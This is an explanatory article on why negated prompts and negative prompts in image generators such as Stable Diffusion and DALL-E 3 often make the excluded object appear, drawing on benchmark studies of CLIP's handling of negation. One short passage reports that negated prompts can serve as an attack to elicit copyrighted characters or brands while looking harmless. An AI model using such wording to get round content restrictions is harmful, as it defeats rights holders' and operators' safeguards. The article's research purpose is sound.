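# Why safety prompts and negative instructions can backfire in image generators

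## How an image generator receives an instruction to leave something out

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 3, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. People who use or run these programs often want to keep something out of the picture, such as a lamp in a product photo, a company's logo or nudity. They write "no nudity" into the prompt, list forbidden words in a separate field, or add safe framing, which means words such as "fully clothed" that signal harmless content. These measures sometimes work, sometimes change nothing, and sometimes backfire by making the unwanted content appear more often than it would without them.

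Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, asked DALL-E 3, a generator from OpenAI, for an image about people thinking and added that it "should not include the pink elephant". The picture contained a pink elephant. Using the separate field can also fail. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) gives an example from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The prompt described a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate and said that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere". The elephant still appeared, even though the separate field also contained the words "a pink elephant".

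If a prompt asks for cheese and no elephant, and an elephant appears, the mention almost certainly put it there, because elephants do not normally appear next to cheese. The effect of an instruction to leave out nudity is harder to judge from a single image, because generators sometimes produce nudity for prompts that never mention it.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators in this field of research are diffusion models. The version that later work builds on comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). In training, the program takes a real image, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has a neural network predict that noise. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. Making a new image then means running the corruption backwards, from pure noise through "gradually less-noisy samples", in the words of *Diffusion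 Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021):

1. Draw a grid of random numbers. A number called the seed fixes the draw, so the same seed always gives the same starting noise.
2. Let the network predict which part of the grid is noise.
3. Subtract a small portion of that prediction.
4. Go back to step 2, usually 30 to 50 times in all.

The generator removes noise in small portions because a network with this training can make only a blurry guess at the picture from pure noise, and each round gives it a slightly clearer grid to work from. The early rounds settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail, so when an instruction takes effect can determine whether it changes the composition or only the details. Stable Diffusion runs this loop on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A separate decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023)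 describes.

The prompt enters through the text encoder, a network that turns it into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors reach the noise-predicting network through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced for this family of models. At every spot in the grid, a cross-attention layer computes a weight for each word vector and blends the vectors in those proportions. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes these weights as a soft alignment between words and regions. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024), Ban, Wang and colleagues plotted the weights for an ordinary prompt about a woman with glasses, and the weight of the word "glasses" settled on her head within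 the first four steps.

Cross-attention alone gives a rather loose fit between prompt and picture. To tighten it, nearly all systems use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program blanks out some captions at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. During sampling it makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

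ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

Here z_t is the noisy grid at step t, c stands for the vectors of the prompt, and ∅ for the vectors of an empty prompt. ε(z_t, c) is the noise that the network predicts with the prompt, ε(z_t, ∅) the noise it predicts without, and ε̂ the combined prediction that the sampler uses. The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no influence, at s = 1 the sampler takes the prediction with the prompt as it stands, and anything higher overshoots on purpose. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with w = s − 1.)

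If the network predicts 0.10 for one cell of the grid without the prompt and 0.14 with it, then at s = 7.5 the sampler uses 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. Guidance has increased the prompt's effect on that cell from 0.04 to 0.30. The formula multiplies the difference regardless of what the words mean, so if the vectors for "no elephant" shift the prediction towards an elephant, guidance amplifies that shift too.

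### Where a wish to exclude can enter

The most obvious place to put the instruction is in the prompt itself. A negated prompt is an ordinary prompt whose wording excludes something, such as "a desk without a lamp", an example from *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026). The word "without" passes through the encoder and cross-attention into the c of the formula, just as "desk" and "lamp" do. If the encoder does not preserve the negation, no later stage can restore it.

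Many interfaces also have a field for a negative prompt. The user enters "lamp" rather than "no lamp", and the sampler uses the vectors of that text in place of ∅, so guidance pushes the image away from "lamp".

Safety guidance uses similar arithmetic on the operator's behalf. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) wrote one fixed list of unsafe concepts, from hate and harassment to brutality and cruelty. At each step the network makes a third prediction, for that list, and the sampler subtracts a correction wherever the image seems to be moving towards those concepts. The user doesn't have to type anything to apply it, and the negative prompt field stays free for other uses.

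The last place for the instruction is the network itself. A safety-tuned model is a generator whose weights have been trained further or edited directly so that it avoids a category such as nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires such a model to stop producing the target and to keep producing everything else as before. Some methods retrain the noise-predicting network. Others recompute only the matrices through which word vectors enter cross-attention. In its summary of the field, *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy computation as a drawback of retraining and lower image quality as a drawback of direct editing. Both kinds of method work without any wording at the time of use, though people still type "no nudity" into such models.

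In many products, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator receives it. When Hwang and colleagues typed "draw love, without white bear" into DALL-E 3, GPT-4 turned it into a paragraph about hearts, sunsets and people holding hands that still ruled out white bears, and the picture contained a white bear. A different rewrite might have left out the bear altogether, and the user would then have credited the image generator with understanding "without". Rewriting also complicates experiments, because two prompts that differ by one phrase can become completely different paragraphs. Ideogram, another commercial generator, lets users turn rewriting off, and Hwang and colleagues did so.

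### No effect, too little effect, backfire

People who complain about negative instructions often mix up three claims: that the instruction has no effect, that it helps less than expected, and that it backfires. A hypothetical example shows what is needed to distinguish them. Three generators draw desks, and someone measures the share of images that contain a lamp.

| Generator | "a desk with a lamp" | "a desk without a lamp" | "a desk" | Effect of "without a lamp" |
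|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 70% | helps, but leaves many lamps |
| B | 95% | 40% | 40% | none |
| C | 95% | 40% | 10% | backfires |

An instruction to leave something out can have no effect, work less well than expected, or backfire. In all three cases, "a desk with no lamp" could produce lamps in 40% of images, 55 points fewer than "a desk with a lamp". Telling the cases apart requires a control, which is the same prompt without the instruction ("a desk"). Showing no effect also requires enough images to rule out a small difference. Showing that the instruction worked less well than expected requires a stated expectation, which for safety purposes is usually that the object never appears. Showing a backfire requires an increase over the control that is too large to attribute to chance.

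Much of the published evidence lacks this column. Gautam and colleagues built the largest benchmark of negated prompts so far, and their index subtracts the object's presence under the negated prompt from its presence under the positive one. All three invented generators would score 0.55 on it. This design can show under-suppression, where some or all of the excluded content stays in the image, but it can't show or rule out a backfire. The benchmark has an "inverse" category for objects that appear under the negated prompt but not under the positive one. That outcome is so extreme that Generator C would almost never produce it, even though it backfires badly.

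A test without proper controls can also make a negative instruction look more effective than it is. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a cup that is not flying". Cups rarely fly, so a generator that ignores the "not" still passes. A generator can also satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench at all. The benchmark therefore negates things that could plausibly appear, and requires every named object to be present for an image to pass.

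Some studies do compare images generated with and without a negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce offensive images, a set known as I2P, and generated ten images for each. Their detectors flagged 39% of the images from plain Stable Diffusion and 18% when a list of unsafe concepts was used as the negative prompt. This large drop shows that naming unwanted content in a negative prompt can reduce it. Ban and colleagues, however, show image pairs in which an object is absent without a negative prompt but appears when a negative prompt naming it is applied only during the first few steps. These pairs are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

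### Counting unsafe images

Deciding whether an image is unsafe is harder than checking it for a lamp, and studies with thousands of images use software to do it. NudeNet detects body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Q16, which is built on CLIP, classifies whole images as harmful or harmless and covers violence and many other kinds of content as well as nudity. Stable Diffusion also comes with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds finished images it flags. The checker doesn't affect what the generator draws, so an experimenter who leaves it on counts only the images that passed the filter.

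NudeNet's users choose which body parts count and how confident the detector must be. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) counts an image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet reports any of nine exposed parts, among them feet, armpits and bellies, with a confidence of at least 0.6. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 in one table and 0.6 in another, to match the earlier papers in each comparison. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used 0.8 to reduce false alarms. A rate from one paper therefore cannot serve as the control for a rate from another.

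The detectors also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested them on generated images whose content they knew. NudeNet was right 99.58% of the time when it flagged an image, but it found only 56.86% of the nude images, and Q16 found only 5.78%. Outside nudity, Q16 tends to flag harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues put the combined false-positive rate of Q16 and NudeNet at about 9%, so some of the 18% in their result is probably harmless. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports that a manual check of its flagged images found six wrongly flagged as showing exposed female genitalia.

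A detector's errors distort a comparison less when its error rate stays constant. If NudeNet misses 43% of nude images under both conditions, a true rise from 40% to 50% is measured as a smaller rise, from 23% to 28%. But when the instruction changes the kind of image, the error rate changes too. Kil and colleagues show NudeNet flagging swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe, and passing images that had collapsed into noise, since noise has no body parts. Suppose that adding "fully clothed" cuts true nudity from 30% of images to 20% but makes another 40% of images show swimsuits, and that the detector flags one swimsuit in five. The measured rate rises from about 17% to about 19%, so an instruction that reduced nudity appears to have backfired. Collapsed images have the opposite effect. Papers on safety often report a defense success rate, the share of test prompts for which a detector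 finds no unsafe content in the image, and a method can raise that rate by ruining the images.

Kil and colleagues compared the weakest setting of safety guidance with plain Stable Diffusion on four sets of prompts assembled to elicit nudity. On one set, Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 63.3% of the images without guidance and 70.9% with it. On another, MMA-Diffusion, the rate rose from 87.1% to 94.0%, while on the remaining two it fell slightly. The Ring-A-Bell rates all fit a total of 79 images, which would mean the rise there was only six images. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in three.

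Researchers have begun to replace these detectors with vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Kil and colleagues had one sort images into four classes, including a class for pictures with nothing relevant in them, so that collapsed images no longer count as safe. Once they merged the "safe" and "partial" classes, the model agreed with the majority of human raters on 82.6% of images, but the raters confirmed only 32 of the 85 images that it had labeled as full violations. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight such models with human raters, and all eight agreed less with the raters when the question contained a negation, such as whether a bench is "non-wooden". Gautam and colleagues avoid this problem by asking their software only whether the thing to be left out is present.

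## Why the text encoder reads "no X" as X

Vision-language models make more mistakes about an image when the question contains a negation, and the text encoders in image generators have a related weakness. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that CLIP, one such encoder, gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. The network that generates the image therefore receives almost the same input for both prompts.

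### What the training rewards

CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, and each summarizes its input as a single vector. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector points in roughly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. The usual measure of how closely two vectors align is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

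Suppose a training batch contains a photo of a dog on grass. The model can match the photo to its caption among thousands if the text encoder conveys only that the caption mentions a dog and grass. The word "not" would matter if the batch also contained the caption "a dog not on the grass". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) points out that even very large batches rarely contain such a pair. An encoder can therefore reach a low training error by treating each caption as a bag of words and ignoring how the words connect.

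People also seldom write captions about what a picture lacks. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images used to train public versions of CLIP. They found a negation word in 2.9 million of its 414 million captions, or 0.70%. Even in those captions, the negation often didn't describe something missing from the picture. One caption, for a photo of ribs, read "You will NOT fail with this technique". From examples like this, an encoder can learn only that "not" has no bearing on the image.

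### Adding words cannot delete one

Hwang and colleagues give a second reason, based on the encoder's architecture. An attention layer updates each word's vector by mixing in a weighted average of other words' vectors. The weights are never negative, so the layer has no direct way to subtract "lamp" when "without" comes before it.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number in a vector measures how much desk it contains and the second how much lamp. "Desk" is (1, 0), "lamp" is (0, 1), and "without" is (0.2, −0.1), a small shift because the word made little difference in training. A crude encoder that adds the three word vectors gives (1.2, 0.9) for "desk without lamp". An encoder that removed the lamp would give (1, 0). The table shows the cosine similarity of both results to three reference vectors.

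| Reference vector | Encoder that adds: (1.2, 0.9) | Encoder that deletes: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| desk + lamp = (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| desk = (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| desk − lamp = (1, −1) | 0.14 | 0.71 |

A different vector for "without" would not fix this. The vector (0, −1) would cancel the lamp, but in "a desk without a chair" it would subtract a lamp and leave the chair in place. The encoder has to compute the correction from the noun that "without" applies to.

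An encoder that uses attention can still learn to handle negation. Real encoders multiply the word vectors by learned matrices before averaging them, then pass the result through further layers, which can reverse a sign. Alhamoud and colleagues also ran their captions through a Sentence Transformer, a text-only encoder that uses attention too. It separated "X" from "not X" along one axis and different objects along another, whereas CLIP's vectors for "X" and "not X" captions overlapped. CLIP's training does little to teach it this distinction.

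Word order also matters, because CLIP's text encoder masks its attention so that each word's vector can draw only on earlier words (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024, *How and where does CLIP process negation?*). In "a desk without a lamp", the vector for "lamp" can reflect "without". But in the SDXL prompt about a pink elephant that "cannot be seen anywhere", "cannot" comes after "elephant", so the vector for "elephant" is the same as if the prompt had ended there. That vector goes to cross-attention along with all the others.

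### The pink elephant measurements

Hwang and colleagues measured how close the real CLIP comes to simply adding word vectors. They paired abstract words with concrete objects in phrases of the form "A not B" and compared each phrase's vector with sums and differences of the vectors for the separate words. The average cosine similarity was 0.859 with A + not + B, 0.792 with A + B, and only 0.273 with A − B. In a separate comparison, a word's vector was much closer to the vector for its negation than to the vector for a synonym.

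These averages fit an encoder that mostly adds, but they make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. Text vectors from models like CLIP usually share a large common component. Adding two vectors doubles that component and subtracting them cancels it, so almost any phrase would look closer to A + B than to A − B. The paper also doesn't report the similarity with A alone, which would be the highest if the encoder had deleted B.

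The researchers then tested image generation. They asked ChatGPT for word pairs, such as despair and cat or wisdom and shoe, and turned them into prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 of the form "draw wisdom without shoe". They checked the images by eye and found the excluded object in 75.54% of them.

The paper reports no rate for "draw wisdom" on its own, so it did not measure a backfire. A backfire is still by far the most likely explanation, because if the exclusion had made no difference, about three quarters of the pictures would have contained a particular cat, shoe or turtle even with no mention of it in the prompt. The size of the effect is unknown. The paper also gives no rate for "draw wisdom with shoe", so "without" may have produced fewer shoes than "with" would have.

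### A trace of the "no" survives

Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a set of 79,000 test examples for models like CLIP. In one of its tasks, the model has to choose the correct description of an image from four, so guessing gives 25%. Most versions of CLIP scored close to that, and the best result was 39%.

CLIP's average score combines very different results for different kinds of question. On photos from the VOC2007 collection, it chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer was a plain statement, such as "This image includes a cat", but only 3% of the time when the right answer was a denial, which is far worse than guessing. Larger models did no better. An encoder that ignores the word "not" would produce this pattern. Given a photo of a cat, it would favor the false sentence "This image does not include a cat" because the word "cat" matches the photo, over the true sentence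 "This image does not include a dog", which names something that isn't there.

In an easier test, Park and colleagues gave CLIP photos of faces and two descriptions of each, such as a person wearing glasses and a person not wearing glasses. Across 40 such attributes, CLIP chose correctly 60.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so it doesn't lose the negation completely.

Quantmeyer and colleagues looked for where CLIP's text encoder keeps information about negation. They used pairs such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", on which CLIP picked the right sentence for the image 68.6% of the time. While CLIP processed the positive sentence, they replaced its internal values at one word and one layer with those from the negated sentence, and measured how much the final score changed. Where CLIP had answered correctly, the effect was concentrated at the word "no" in the early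 layers. Around the fourth layer it shifted to the last two positions in the sentence, and the final position supplies the summary vector. But the parts of the attention layers that respond to "no" behaved the same way whether CLIP was right or wrong, which suggests that CLIP passes on information about the negation but that this information doesn't determine its answer.

Sammani and colleagues found the same trace with a different method. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's internal vectors to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time.

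Two groups of vectors can be nearly identical and still be this easy to separate. If the vectors in the desk example had a third number, set to 0.1 for sentences that contain a negation and 0 for the rest, a classifier could sort every sentence by that number alone. The lamp value would stay at 0.9, and the cosine similarity would hardly change. The 99% result therefore shows that the encoder registers whether a sentence contains a negation, but not that it connects the negation with the lamp.

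The direction that the classifier found turned out to be useful, though. Sammani and colleagues pushed the encoder's vectors along it at every layer:

h′ = (1 − α) · h + α · ‖h‖ · w

Here h is the original vector, ‖h‖ is its length, w is the negation direction with length 1, and α is the strength of the push, which worked best at 0.13. The researchers then searched 25,000 photos with queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The top result fitted the query 54.3% of the time, up from 44.9%, without retraining CLIP. Later layers can apparently make some use of the negation signal once it is strong enough. But almost half the top results were still wrong, and the experiment tested image search, not image generation.

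Encoders that match text with sound have the same problem. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) applied a similar push to several of them. One model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 43.5% to 54.5%, but searches through the full collection improved by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The push can reorder a few options without moving every recording that contains the unwanted sound lower in the search results.

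There may be a limit to what any single vector can do. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof for an idealized space in which concepts are spread evenly:

1. "No lamp" should be less similar to pictures of lamps than to pictures of anything else. The best place for it is directly opposite "lamp".
2. For the same reason, "no chair" belongs directly opposite "chair".
3. "No lamp" and "no chair" should be more similar to each other than "lamp" and "chair" are, since most pictures contain neither.
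4. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the third requirement fails.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) avoids this problem by treating a negation as a region of the space instead of a point. Vectors for one concept form a tight cluster, so "no lamp" can mean everything outside the lamp cluster. That suits a search engine, which can check whether a picture falls inside the region. A generator still needs particular vectors, so someone has to choose a point in that region. However, Stable Diffusion receives a vector for each word, so a proof about single vectors doesn't settle what it could learn.

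### What a prompt rewriter changes

A language model that rewrites the prompt, as in DALL-E 3, can remove the negation by dropping the unwanted word, and it can add other things to draw. But if the rewritten prompt still names the unwanted object, the text encoder still has to process the negation, now in a longer text.

This happened with the request for love without a white bear. GPT-4's version correctly kept the exclusion, specifying an image "without using any representations of white bears", but this put the words "white bears" in the image generator's prompt. It also added "a caring gesture between animals of different species", which directly prompted the generator to draw animals. We can't tell from this one picture how much the exclusion and the addition each contributed to the bear.

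In a single chat session, Hwang and colleagues also repeatedly asked DALL-E 3 for pictures without a pink elephant, and the elephant became more prominent. This may be because each new request adds another mention of the elephant to the conversation that the language model works from. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

They describe such prompts as a possible attack, because a request that appears to forbid a copyrighted character looks harmless to a person but can still produce the character. Their examples from Ideogram include both characters and brands.

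### Generators that use a language model as their encoder

Many newer generators have replaced CLIP with a language model or combined CLIP with a text-only encoder such as Google's T5. The language model passes its internal vectors straight to the network that draws the image, without rewriting the prompt.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the effect of such a change alone. They trained 27 generators with the Stable Diffusion 2 design on the same 46 million images, varying only the text encoder and how they extracted its vectors. GPT-4o then scored how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. The last column below is the difference between the two scores.

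| Text encoder | All prompts | Prompts with negation | Shortfall on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.622 | 0.480 | 0.142 |
| T5 | 0.741 | 0.599 | 0.142 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer | 0.675 | 0.524 | 0.151 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | 0.769 | 0.630 | 0.139 |
| bge-Gemma2, all layers | 0.789 | 0.712 | 0.077 |

Every replacement in the table beats CLIP on negation, but T5 and the language model Mistral improve about as much on other prompts, so the gap between negation and other prompts stays about the same. Only bge-Gemma2, a language model trained further to produce vectors that capture a text's meaning, narrows the gap. Mistral does worse than T5 when the generator uses only Mistral's last layer, which was the usual practice, but better when the generator averages all of Mistral's layers.

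A better encoder solves only part of the problem because the image network also learned from captions, which mostly described what was visible. Even if the vectors for "no lamp" are very different from those for "lamp", the network has seen few examples of what to draw for "no lamp". Replacing the encoder with a version of CLIP given extra training on negation has had mixed results. When Park and colleagues did this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images that showed the subject and left out the excluded thing rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. Elfatairy and colleagues used the same encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a test that mixes positive and negated statements, and accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, although their two runs also differed in guidance scale.

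Elfatairy and colleagues also tested newer generators, including Qwen-Image, which uses a language model to encode its prompts. Nine of the eleven generators they tested did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Language models also have difficulty with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated questions and found serious weaknesses. Performance first fell and then rose as models got larger.

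Learned associations are a further obstacle. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a bakery without bread", for which generators often draw bread anyway, while "a room without bread" usually works. Pictures of bakeries nearly always contain bread, so the word "bakery" can produce bread even if the encoder handles "without" correctly. In the desk example, the word "desk" would itself suggest a lamp to some degree. This is under-suppression, not necessarily a backfire, because a plain "bakery" prompt would produce bread too. Adding T5 to CLIP doesn't remove the problem. Stable Diffusion 3, which uses both, averaged 0.512 on the paper's negated prompts, against 0.460 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

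Wisdom and shoes are no more closely related than rooms and bread, yet Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually drew the shoe, or whichever object the prompt excluded. One likely reason is that wisdom has no definite appearance, so the excluded object was often the only thing in the prompt that the generator could easily draw, whereas a room gives it plenty to draw. The 75.54% figure may therefore be a poor guide to prompts that describe an ordinary scene.

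### The comparison with the white bear

Hwang and colleagues named their finding after an effect in human psychology. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and the people kept thinking of it. The comparison is a useful reminder that naming a thing can evoke it, but it fails in several ways as an explanation of image generators.

A person who tries not to think of a bear understands the instruction and has to keep checking whether they are following it. According to Wegner's later theory, this checking brings the bear back, especially when the person is tired or distracted. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) imitated distraction in nine language models by placing other text between the instruction and the test. CLIP's text encoder, by contrast, processes the whole prompt in one pass, with no intention to suppress anything and no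 process that checks for failure.

In the strong form of the human effect, suppressing a thought can make it more accessible than mentioning it would. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested for this by measuring how easily a concept could be recovered from a language model's internal vectors. Recovery was easiest when the text simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the text told the model to suppress it, and far harder when the concept was absent. Only a few individual attention heads reversed the order of mention and suppression. If image generators follow the same overall order, "without a bear" will produce fewer bears than "with a bear" but more than a prompt that doesn't mention bears, so the instruction will still backfire.

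The comparison also fails at the drawing stage. An illustrator asked to draw love without white bears will probably think of a white bear, but will have no trouble leaving it out of the picture.

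## How often current generators draw what they were told to leave out

The pink elephant tests used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which newer generators have surpassed. Three studies from 2026 tested negated prompts on more recent models, and all three found that the excluded thing still appears often. Only one also measured how often it appears when the prompt doesn't name it, which is needed to tell whether the negation backfired.

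### How much a negation removes

Gautam and colleagues had a language model write 759,869 pairs of prompts from a list of 5,082 objects. One prompt in each pair requests something and the other excludes it, as in "A tiger is present in a dense jungle clearing" and "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing". They generated images for about 152,000 of the pairs with FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, three open-weight models that anyone can download. Cost and usage limits kept the tests of closed models, which run only on their makers' servers, much smaller: 1,200 pairs for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 717 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and 228 for Midjourney v7.

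Three programs scored every image from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the object. One was CLIP, another answers questions about images, and the third locates objects. The researchers used the median of the three scores as the object's presence. Their index is the object's presence when the prompt asks for it minus its presence when the prompt says to leave it out. A perfect generator scores 1, and one that ignores negation scores 0.

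Suppose the three programs score the lamp 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80 in the picture of "a desk with a lamp", and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.70 in the picture of "a desk without a lamp". The medians are 0.80 and 0.60, so the index is 0.20. The second program's score fell by 0.70, but the index is less than a third of that. Something similar happened with the real scores, because CLIP's score mostly stayed between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture showed. When one of the other programs scored above that range and the other below it, the median was CLIP's score.

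The open-weight models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. These scores are low partly because the median is insensitive, but even the question-answering program, which responded most to negation, measured an average drop of only 0.09 to 0.16. Human raters, who saw each image with the name of the object but without the prompt, still found the object in 87.3% of the negated images they judged. Those images came from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, so the figure doesn't cover the closed models.

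The software and the raters agreed much less about individual pairs. Gautam and colleagues sorted the pairs into classes such as "success" (the object is there on request and gone under negation) and "always present". The two sets of labels matched 42% of the time, barely better than chance. Raters classed 6.2% of a representative sample as successes, while the software classed 0.5% that way. The researchers also set the cutoffs between classes by hand, and changing them moved the share of pairs that fitted no clear class from 10% to 97%. The evidence that negation removes little is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any of the class percentages.

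Inversions, in which the object appears only under the negated prompt, were very rare. The software found five in about 456,000 cases, and the raters found three in 600. Only about 0.6% of pairs could have qualified, because an inversion requires a presence score of 0.3 or less under the positive prompt. Regardless of how high either score was, 4.2% to 8.3% of pairs scored at least 0.10 higher under the negated prompt, though some of that is random variation between images.

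A negative instruction can backfire without producing an inversion, as one published example shows. The prompt described a rural highway with green fields and said there was "not an ambulance on the road". All three open-weight models drew an ambulance. They also drew one when the prompt asked for it, so the software classed the pair of prompts as "always present". But a prompt for a rural highway with green fields would rarely produce an ambulance if it didn't mention one, so the negated sentence almost certainly caused the models to draw it.

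### Some negations are harder than others

The wording of the negation made a difference in all three open-weight models:

| Generator | Antonym ("dirty" for "clean") | Prefix or suffix ("unlit") | "No" or "not" ("no streetlights") |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

An antonym such as "dirty" probably works best because it gives the generator something to draw, whereas "no streetlights" mentions only what should be missing. Even so, the best score in the table is far from 1.

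In the tests behind the example of the bakery without bread, Park and colleagues scored four generators on each of six negating words. Scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 out of 1 for "nobody", but only from 0.17 to 0.41 for "without". The words were tested with different scenes, and a generator can satisfy "nobody" by drawing a place that would have been empty anyway, so these scores don't show that people should write "nobody" wherever they can.

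Elfatairy and colleagues kept the scenes the same and used 4,800 prompts that name ordinary objects and either assert or deny something about them, such as a color, a material or a position. Eleven open-weight setups each generated four images per prompt, 211,200 in all. Software checked the objects and each statement separately, and its results matched the majority of human raters slightly better than individual raters matched one another.

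Negation lowered the pass rate most for color. When the prompt asked for a color ("a red cup"), 85.0% of images passed, compared with 31.3% when it excluded one ("a non-red cup"). Negation made little difference when the prompt was about whether one object was near another (45.8% against 43.2%). Images passed slightly more often when the prompt excluded a position in depth, such as "in front of", than when it asked for one, but in more than half of the passes for exclusion, the software couldn't tell which object was in front.

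Telling the generators to leave out a color probably made them much more likely to use it. They drew the object correctly in at least 85% of the images that asked for a color. If they did equally well when the prompt excluded a color, then at least 54% of those images must have failed because of the forbidden color. The benchmark uses ten colors about equally often, so if the forbidden color were unrelated to the object's usual color, a generator would use it about one time in ten when the prompt didn't mention it. The true rate is likely higher, because the researchers chose plausible colors and their software also fails images in which the forbidden color is nearly tied for the best match. But that rate would have to exceed one in two to explain the failures without a backfire. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that a control prompt with no color would distinguish a backfire from this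 baseline rate, but they leave that test for future work.

Their results also show why a high score on negation can mislead. FLUX.2-dev satisfied 76.3% of single positive statements and 42.6% of single negated ones. Janus-Pro-7B satisfied 55.2% of the positive statements but had the best result on the negated ones, 54.8%. It may handle "not" better, or it may follow less of what a prompt says about color and position and so satisfy many negations by accident. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the test, did better on negated statements than on positive ones, probably not because it handles negation well.

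*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of prompt following, also found that skill at negation is only weakly related to general skill. On average, generators' scores on the other 26 abilities accounted for 89.6% of the differences between models on any one ability, but for negation they accounted for only 38.7%. On short English prompts, Qwen-Image passed 28% of the negation checks despite an overall score of 78, while BLIP3-o-Next passed 60% with an overall score of 65.

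### A horse in the bathroom

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, ran the control that the other studies lack. Their negated prompts mostly exclude things nobody would expect in the scene. One is for a bathroom with sinks and mirrors and "no horse anywhere in the scene", another for a Boston terrier on a couch with a shoe and "not a single sandwich". For the control, the researchers replaced the object's name with a blank and generated the images again. They used a language model to check whether the object was there, and on this kind of prompt its output always matched the human labels.

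| Generator | Object appears when the prompt excludes it by name | Object appears when its name is blank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 12% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 1% |

The last five rows are open-weight models, and the instruction backfired badly in all five. Their increases are far larger than the margins of error, which are at most 13 percentage points. The increases for Ideogram and Gemini are small enough that chance might account for them, and GPT-Image-1.5 shows no increase. The control prompt keeps the words "no" and "anywhere in the scene", so it isn't exactly the same prompt with the instruction removed. That hardly matters here, because horses don't appear in pictures of bathrooms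 with or without those words.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Park and colleagues that generators reliably remove things only loosely connected to the scene, such as bread in an ordinary room. A horse has no connection to a bathroom. Their claim rests mainly on example images, so the control experiment deserves more weight.

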